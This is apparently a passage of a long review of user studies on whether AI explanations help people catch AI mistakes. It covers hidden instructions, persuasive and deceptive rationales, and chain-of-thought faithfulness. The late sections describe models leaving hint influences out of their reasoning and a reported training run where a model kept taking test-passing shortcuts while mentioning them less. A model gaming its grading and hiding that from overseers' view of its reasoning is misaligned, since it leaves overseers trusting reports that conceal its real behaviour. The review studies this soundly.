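Thinking aloud probably made Chen and colleagues' participants pay more attention than usual. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what people do when unobserved. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, they saw either no explanation or feature importance shown as highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

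In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that people weren't taking the task seriously. But accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's recommendations, and those who took under two seconds over their final choice were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20. Harder cases probably took longer, so the lower accuracy of slower choices doesn't mean that reading explanations made people worse. Always following the AI would have scored 73%, so the overall gain doesn't show that people used the explanations well.

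The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People had little to gain from reading the explanation, so it made sense to skip it. Across all cases, they spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Explanations slowed people down, especially written ones. The final choice took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none. People seem to read selectively, as the cost-benefit account suggests. The danger is that they skip explanations when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

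### Evidence without the argument

If people check only when it is easy, a designer could give them what they need to check and leave out the AI's argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They could all search the web, and some also had an AI fact-checker that found sources, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

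The AI was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people were correct on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was correct on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was correct on 71.3%. The researchers therefore proposed giving these 280 sentences to people and letting the AI decide the rest. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, to find out what kind of help worked best on the 280 sentences.

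Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. (The paper gives two figures for accuracy without help, 67% and 69%.) When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong.

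These results suggest that an AI can find useful evidence even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it. But people who saw only the evidence had no verdict to follow, which may have mattered as much as the quotations they saw. Showing the verdict alone also improved decisions when the AI was right, and its harm when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant. The two kinds of help therefore differed less than Jain and colleagues suggest when they describe evidence as the only kind that improved decisions when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong.

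The benefit also didn't last. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people used evidence to decide the rest, accuracy across all the sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But many of the people with evidence had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate.

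*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they have both the evidence and the AI's argument. The experiment is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. 208 crowdworkers saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and a confidence score. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. Everyone could click to read the two documents the AI had used.

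In early trials, participants focused on the documents and largely ignored the AI. So the researchers set a five-minute limit and asked them to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, rather than whether the claim was true.

Even then, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. People who saw an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the AI more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

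Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved decisions. But easy access may have been important. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI's answers linked to outside sources, and people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

The researchers had removed the sources' names so that familiar ones wouldn't influence participants, but participants still tried to judge how reliable each document was. A reader can quickly compare a claim with a quotation, but this verifies the claim only if the reader has good reason to trust the quotation's source.

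## Do explanations written by language models work better?

A language model can explain its recommendation for a particular case in ordinary language within a few seconds, whereas Bansal and colleagues had to write their LSAT explanations by hand. If older explanations failed because people struggled to interpret them, explanations from a language model might work better.

A language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. In most experiments so far, these explanations have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The main exception is a small experiment with LSAT questions, in which people who read the explanations corrected more mistakes and outperformed the AI.

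### A case for every answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant ended up agreeing with it. Those who avoided a mistake had usually checked a source.

The main experiment had 308 participants. Kim and colleagues turned surprising facts from two children's books into questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They kept 12 questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the incorrect answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph defending each answer.

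Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right on four of them. Theta's recommendation came alone, with a rationale, with links to three sources, or with both.

| | Recommendation alone | With rationale | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

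Rationales increased reliance on both right and wrong recommendations. Without sources, people rated the justification for a wrong answer about as highly as the justification for a right one (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Rationales also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. When the recommendation was wrong, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% without a rationale to 28% with one.

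The choice of questions exaggerates how much of this Theta caused, since many people would have made the same mistake alone. Even without a rationale, people followed wrong recommendations more often than right ones, probably because they already believed the wrong answers.

Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, ChatGPT answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the wrong recommendations when the rationale contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no rationale. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That might help, but the contradictions in this study may have done little more than cancel the harm from having a rationale.

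Sources helped both when the recommendation was right and when it was wrong, as Fok and Weld's emphasis on verification would predict. When it was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which Kim and colleagues stress is not always true of those that language models provide.

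### Longer rationales, more confidence

Rationales could still be useful if people could tell good ones from weak ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Participants read a question along with a language model's answer and rationale, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

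A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and researchers can use these as a confidence score that users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues compared this score with people's estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be right. For each, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

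| | Model's hidden confidence | People reading ordinary rationales | People reading rationales worded to match the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the ordinary rationales conveyed little of it to people. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions.

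In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the rationale. For trivia answers, a typical long rationale had 95 words and a short one had 24. People were more confident in answers with longer rationales, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could tell them apart about as well when the answer came with a statement of confidence and no rationale.

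The last column of the table comes from the same experiment. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's hidden confidence. They chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on these data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figure was 0.65, which is still better than the figure for ordinary rationales.

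Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants know when to doubt it, but didn't improve their own answers, because those who doubted the model usually didn't know the right answer themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, 82% of participants' answers matched the model's. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

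Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the rationales sound too sure. One is that developers train language models on people's ratings, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has stated an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

People can also overestimate how well they have done with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on LSAT-style problems. People with access to a language model scored about three points above a baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

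### More persuasion, same accuracy

In Kim and Steyvers's experiments, people mostly faced questions they couldn't answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which ordinary people might have some useful intuition. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person, such as education or study time, and a recommendation from GPT-4o.

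One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw a rationale that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to answer first and then explain, so the written reasons could not have led to the answer. To encourage people to read the rationale, the researchers made it appear word by word, as in a chatbot, and showed the response buttons only at the end. Participants learned after each case whether they were right.

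Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive rationales to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a rationale, but the increase over the recommendation alone was statistically significant only for the neutral version. The extremely persuasive rationales contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

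The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong recommendations, an analysis they had not planned. In some groups, reliance on wrong recommendations rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This would explain why people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. About 31% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw a neutral rationale or none, compared with about 23% when they saw a persuasive one, but that difference could be due to chance.

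### The LSAT exception

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, similarly found no benefit on one task but a large benefit on another. They started with visual puzzles in which a person must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, and then an explanation, either a rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the recommendation and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence stayed about the same after the recommendation and rose after the explanation.

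A second experiment compared separate groups of 20 people, using puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Rationales gave no significant advantage over the recommendation alone. People who saw rationales followed 84.2% of right recommendations, but when the recommendation was wrong, they rejected it and found the right answer only 16.2% of the time.

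The third experiment used ten LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on 60% of them and 20 people per condition.

| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

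As supporters of explanations hope, people who read ChatGPT-5's rationales followed more right recommendations and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only the recommendations. They scored 12.5 points higher than the AI and 24 points higher than the recommendation-only group. About two-thirds of the 24-point advantage came from following right recommendations, and the rest from correcting wrong ones.

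The evidence on corrections is limited. Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong recommendations, four per person. The group with ChatGPT-5's rationales corrected 38 of them, and the group without those rationales corrected 22. All 80 came from the same few questions, so one revealing rationale could account for much of the difference. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in corrections is significant by itself. Nobody answered the LSAT questions unaided, so the experiment can't show that a person with the AI did better than a person alone.

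### Is a flawed argument easier to spot in words?

An LSAT question contains everything a person needs to answer it, so a reader can compare each claim in a rationale with the passage and look for a step that doesn't follow. A reader checking a rationale for a visual puzzle has to translate its sentences back into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between written rationales and visual puzzles may be one reason for the different results, but they note that the experiments also used different AI models and kinds of explanation.

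People who read expert-written rationales scored 17 points lower than people who read ChatGPT-5's rationales for the same LSAT questions. Both kinds were arguments in words, which suggests that verbal logic alone is not enough. Cohen and colleagues took the expert rationales from Bansal's experiment, where they did no better than a confidence score. Marusich and colleagues cite another LSAT experiment, by Bo and colleagues, in which responses from a language model improved people's accuracy by 10% but left it 4% below the model's own.

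Cohen and colleagues' prompts suggest that comparing comments on several options may have helped people more than having the argument in words. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, and showed participants its unedited explanations. So people apparently saw a comment on the right answer even when the AI recommended a wrong one. Each expert-written rationale, by contrast, covered a single answer.

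The comments may also have helped people understand the questions. The participants were science and engineering students paid in Israeli shekels, so many were probably reading in a second language. To help separate these possibilities, an experiment could use the same questions and model and vary only whether the rationale covers one option or all four.

### Following more without catching more

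Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested rationales on a practical judgement with a larger sample in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications (such as mileage), and from both together. Everyone saw the overall recommendation. Some also saw the two separate assessments, and half saw a short rationale for each assessment they were shown.

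| Accuracy | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| With separate assessments | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations improved accuracy, but in their list of contributions they write that explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Both descriptions are consistent with their detailed results. Explanations raised accuracy by about three points on average, because people followed 74.6% of right recommendations with explanations and 69.9% without. People overruled 37.7% of wrong recommendations with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

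The AI was right on 75% of the cars, and every group would have scored higher by always following it, so following it more often was bound to help. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The average effect was barely significant in a one-sided test, and the gain among people who saw only the overall recommendation was not significant (*p* = 0.150).

The separate assessments show that extra information can persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the recommendation. Yet when the assessments agreed, people who saw them overruled 25.0% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. A rationale could have explained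 what the disagreement meant, but the researchers' prompts prohibited GPT-5.1 from revealing any disagreement in its overall rationale.

### An AI that makes too many mistakes

In most of these experiments, the AI was much less accurate than current models are on similar questions. Kim and colleagues set Theta's accuracy at 50% by requesting arguments for wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that their AI would be right 60% of the time, and Mishra and colleagues chose cars so that theirs would be right 75% of the time.

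This keeps the experiments manageable. With an AI that was right 98% of the time, Cohen and colleagues would have needed about 400 people per condition, instead of 20, to observe 80 wrong recommendations.

But the AI's accuracy can change which kind of help looks best. The next table combines the rates at which Kim's participants followed right and wrong recommendations with three levels of AI accuracy. The first row matches the experiment, and the other two are projections.

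| AI's accuracy | Recommendation alone | With rationale | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 75% | 55.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| 95% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

When the AI is right half the time, sources alone work best. When it is right 95% of the time, adding a rationale to the sources improves accuracy by almost six points, even though it also makes people follow more wrong recommendations. But no form of help in the table brings people close to the 95% accuracy they would get by always following the AI.

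The same arithmetic weakens the LSAT result. If people kept following 89.2% of right recommendations and correcting 47.5% of wrong ones, they would outperform the AI only if the AI's accuracy was below about 81%. Above that, they would lose more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

People would probably also change their habits, since someone who rarely sees the AI make a mistake has less reason to check its rationale. The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, because a better model is likely to stop making the obvious ones first. Some of the flaws in the explanations used in these experiments may come from how the researchers produced the wrong answers. ChatGPT had the right population figures for Brazil and contradicted itself because Kim and colleagues had asked it to defend a false claim. A model that has the figures wrong could give a consistent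 argument for the same answer. However, Kim and colleagues also saw such contradictions occur naturally when they watched people use ChatGPT.

Selecting difficult questions can also make people seem more overconfident than they are. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions, but on only 63% of those that Steyvers and colleagues showed to participants. People who expected the AI to be about as accurate as usual would have overestimated it. The selection of questions can't explain all of the overestimation, because people also overestimated PaLM 2, which was almost as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

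Marusich and colleagues chose examples that roughly preserved GPT-4o's accuracy, which was between 67% and 76% depending on the task and the prompt. Even a far better model might be only slightly more accurate, because facts such as a student's age and study time don't determine whether the student passes. Their finding that rationales left accuracy unchanged may therefore apply to newer models on similar predictions. It is less informative about tasks such as LSAT questions, where people can check a rationale against the text.

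## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

A reader who checks a rationale against an LSAT passage may find faults in it, but can't tell whether it describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can fail in three ways, as a recommendation to refuse a loan illustrates:

- A false statement about the case. The explanation says that the applicant missed two payments last year, but her file shows none.
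- An invalid argument for a correct answer. The explanation says that she rents her home and that most people who default are renters. Both statements are true, but most people who repay may be renters too. Refusal is right for a different reason, which is that her income can't cover her debts.
- An unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer. The explanation cites her debts, which are real and a good reason to refuse. But the model would have refused anyone from her postcode.

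The loan officer can catch the false statement by checking the file, and the invalid argument by thinking it through. But nothing on the screen reveals the unfaithful account, so someone would have to change the postcode and rerun the model to see whether the recommendation changed.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) raises the possibility that a faulty explanation could be useful by exposing a model's deficiencies and so discouraging people from trusting it. This works only if people notice the fault and the model's answer is also wrong.

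### False reasons for false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested wrong explanations on 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each one, and could then revise the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. For 289 participants, the feedback was only a label, such as "This is TRUE". The other 300 also saw a reason.

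GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated the reasons by completing the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". It could therefore generate reasons for either answer, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. For example, it supported a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event with the claim that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour.

| Change in belief (points on the five-point scale) | Wrong label alone | Added by a deceptive explanation |
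|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The figures for true headlines may be too large. The regression includes interaction terms, and if −1.72 and −0.72 are among them, they must be added to the figures above them. The falls would then be about 1.0 and 0.4 points. Either way, the explanation increased the effect of the wrong label by 40% to 45%.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that false claims may persuade because they are novel or emotional. The limits of the rating scale could also explain the difference, if people's first ratings leaned towards the truth. A person who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest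 explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

The researchers did not ask these participants whether they had noticed anything wrong, but they did compare logically valid and invalid explanations. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (*p* = 0.02). That is about as much as explanations added on average, so invalid logic seems to have removed much of their extra persuasive power. The effect of the wrong label remained. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones concerned different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe.

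Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect people from deceptive explanations. Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation might have made them feel well informed.

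False statements can be hard to catch even for people who are looking for them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes an example from a companion task on trivia. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and counts the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. A professional fact-checker had instructed the researchers, and each of them had checked the explanations independently. Different participants did the trivia task, so the mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines.

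Wrong explanations can also do harm when the recommendation is right. A loan officer who reads fifty times that renters default may start refusing renters when the AI is switched off. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) call this a misinformation effect. They found that incorrect explanations damaged people's reasoning, their knowledge of how to do a task, and the joint performance of the person and the AI. In an experiment on identifying bird species, with 136 participants, incorrect explanations and people's level of expertise both influenced how people relied on the AI and how well the pair performed.

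### Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 crowdworkers directly whether an AI's reasoning contained an error. Each worker saw one everyday moral scenario, presented as a picture and a short text, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable shown below.

The researchers began with sound reasoning written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. They then damaged some of it, either by weakening the argument with a missing step or a contradiction, or by adding a false statement about the case, a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the data set that supplied the scenarios.

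| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some of the people who reported an error were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported one in sound reasoning. If the same share would have reported an error in any explanation, only about 28% of the remaining readers noticed a missing step, compared with 63% for a contradiction and 60% for an invented detail. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because it isn't in the text, so the reader has to work out what the argument needs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also have filled in the step themselves because it seemed too obvious to state.

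These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where nobody asks the reader to look for errors. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants weren't asked to look for errors, and most missed even the hidden instruction.

When the AI's reasoning was flawed, people who noticed a fault agreed with its verdict less (an average of 3.30, versus 4.08) and trusted the AI less (1.99, versus 3.12) than people who missed it. The ratings from people who missed the fault were close to those for sound reasoning. This fits the hope that a bad explanation can serve as a warning, but disliking the verdict could also have led people to search the argument for a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether noticing faults improved decisions either, because participants rated the AI's moral verdicts and made no decisions of their own.

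Readers were also less likely to report errors when the reasoning was worded confidently than when it was hedged. The researchers added phrases such as "without doubt" to some versions and "might" or "perhaps" to others. Counting sound and flawed reasoning together, readers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

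Missing steps were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. A second AI could check for them, but they were also the hardest fault for the same six models to detect. The models caught between 30% and 68% of missing steps, compared with between 70% and 94% of contradictions. In a further test, a prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning, so readers would have to dismiss many warnings.

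### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

An unfaithful account can be true and logical, so readers may not detect it by looking for false statements and bad arguments. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote its rationales only after answering. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then draw their answer from it. This reasoning is more likely to be faithful, but it may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

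Researchers test for wrong explanations by adding a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours one of the options the model rejected. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's option, because in those cases the hint presumably changed the answer. If the new reasoning never mentions the professor, it has left out something that affected the answer.

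*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on 12 reasoning models. A version of Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, classified the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where hints influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The figures depend heavily on the judge. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6%. Sonnet scored OLMo-3-7B-Think at 56.9% and the larger OLMo-3.1-32B-Think at 81.0%, while the second method gave them 80.2% and 71.9%, so the methods rank the two models' faithfulness in opposite order. Both averages are well below 100%, but neither method would be much help to a buyer choosing the more honest model.

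*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to reconsider option C, and it finds a good argument for it. Reasoning that gives only this argument omits why the model reconsidered, but it may accurately describe what settled the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it. Counting mentions is therefore a rough measure of faithfulness. It works best when the hint is the only reason for the change, which is hard to establish in practice.

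Training can make models leave more out of their explanations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty gave the model an incentive to stop writing about shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

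Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the forum posts *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

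If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging progress by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved, although it had grown by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to the systems people use. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

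At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning still had some value as evidence. Developers might unintentionally cause a similar change in ordinary explanations. If people give poor ratings to explanations that reveal a weak reason, training on those ratings could teach a model to give a better-sounding reason while still using the weak one.

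### Does faithfulness matter if the answer is right?

Fok and Weld's view is that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision that can be checked, and this holds for some loans. Suppose the bank has a rule against lending to anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of their income. The officer can look up the debts, apply the rule and refuse the loan. The decision is correct, and the model's use of postcodes did not affect it.

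In most loan decisions, by contrast, the officer can confirm that the debts are high but not that the applicant will default. Her confidence therefore has to rest partly on the AI having weighed the evidence sensibly. She is judging the AI as well as its answer, and an unfaithful explanation misleads her about how the AI reached that answer.

The damage also builds up over many cases. Suppose the model refuses three applicants because of their shared postcode, but its explanations cite one applicant's debts, another's short employment history and a third's recent credit applications. All three statements are true and are fair reasons for caution. The officer can check every explanation carefully and still never discover the pattern. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the postcode in the first case.

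Finding such a weakness can improve decisions enough to matter. Suppose one scan in ten has a mark left by a portable scanner, and an AI is right on 50% of those scans and 95% of the rest. A doctor who is right on 80% of both kinds would score 90.5% if she always followed the AI. If the explanations showed when the AI had relied on the mark, she could learn to decide those cases herself and would score 93.5%. If they described plausible shadows instead, she would have to find the weakness from the patients' later outcomes, which might take months to reach her or never reach her at all.

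The doctor wouldn't need every explanation to be faithful. Even if the AI mentioned the mark only 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate in *Lie to Me*, there would be a 92% chance of at least one mention in five marked cases. But this assumes that the omissions are independent. A model that always omits one kind of influence could have a good average score for faithfulness without revealing the weakness the doctor most needs to know about.

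She would also have to read the explanations closely enough to notice. Park and colleagues warn that people may not examine even faithful reasoning when the verdict feels right, and an AI with 90.5% accuracy will usually seem right.

The argument for faithfulness is sound where people can't verify answers, as in most medical and lending decisions. There is much less evidence that faithfulness helps people in practice. Danry's participants judged 20 unrelated headlines and Park's judged one scenario each, so neither group had much chance to learn an AI's weaknesses. Neither experiment compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones that were equally true and logical.

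The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment, where people successfully overruled the AI after seeing that it had been wrong about two similar cases. Those examples did not depend on the AI's account of itself. A doctor or loan officer who wants to know where an AI goes wrong is probably safer relying on a record of its past mistakes than on its own explanations, at least while those explanations leave out as much as they do now.

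## Does it matter what the explanation says and when it appears?

Most of the explanations in these experiments supported the AI's answer and appeared next to it. Designers can add arguments against the answer, compare it with the answer a person would probably give, or delay the explanation until the person has thought about the decision. Each change is expected to make people reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. A few designs have done this in a single experiment. Others led people to reject more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, or had no clear effect on either.

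### The case against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested arguments for and against an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an argument about physics but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as correct or incorrect. Four of the answers were correct.

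The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text it had written before answering. A third group saw a summary of that trace. For the fourth group, a second model wrote an argument for the answer, and for the fifth it wrote arguments on both sides.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
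|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

(The paper's figures don't agree perfectly. Working backwards from its overall accuracy gives rejection rates of about 47% for the answer alone and 45% for the trace.)

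People were equally accurate with the trace and with the two-sided arguments, but for different reasons. With the trace, they accepted more right answers and rejected about as many wrong ones as before. The two-sided arguments raised both their acceptance of right answers and their rejection of wrong ones by about seven points.

People accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, whether they saw the trace or arguments for both sides. The gap was 6 points for people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether the trace or the two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the AI is right. If these acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of its answers correctly with the trace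 and 66% with both sides.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%), lower for those who saw a one-sided argument (43.9%), and lowest for those who saw both sides (40.9%). By the researchers' definition, every kind of explanation reduced false trust, although they write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. The one-sided argument did make people accept more wrong answers, but only about four more in every hundred.

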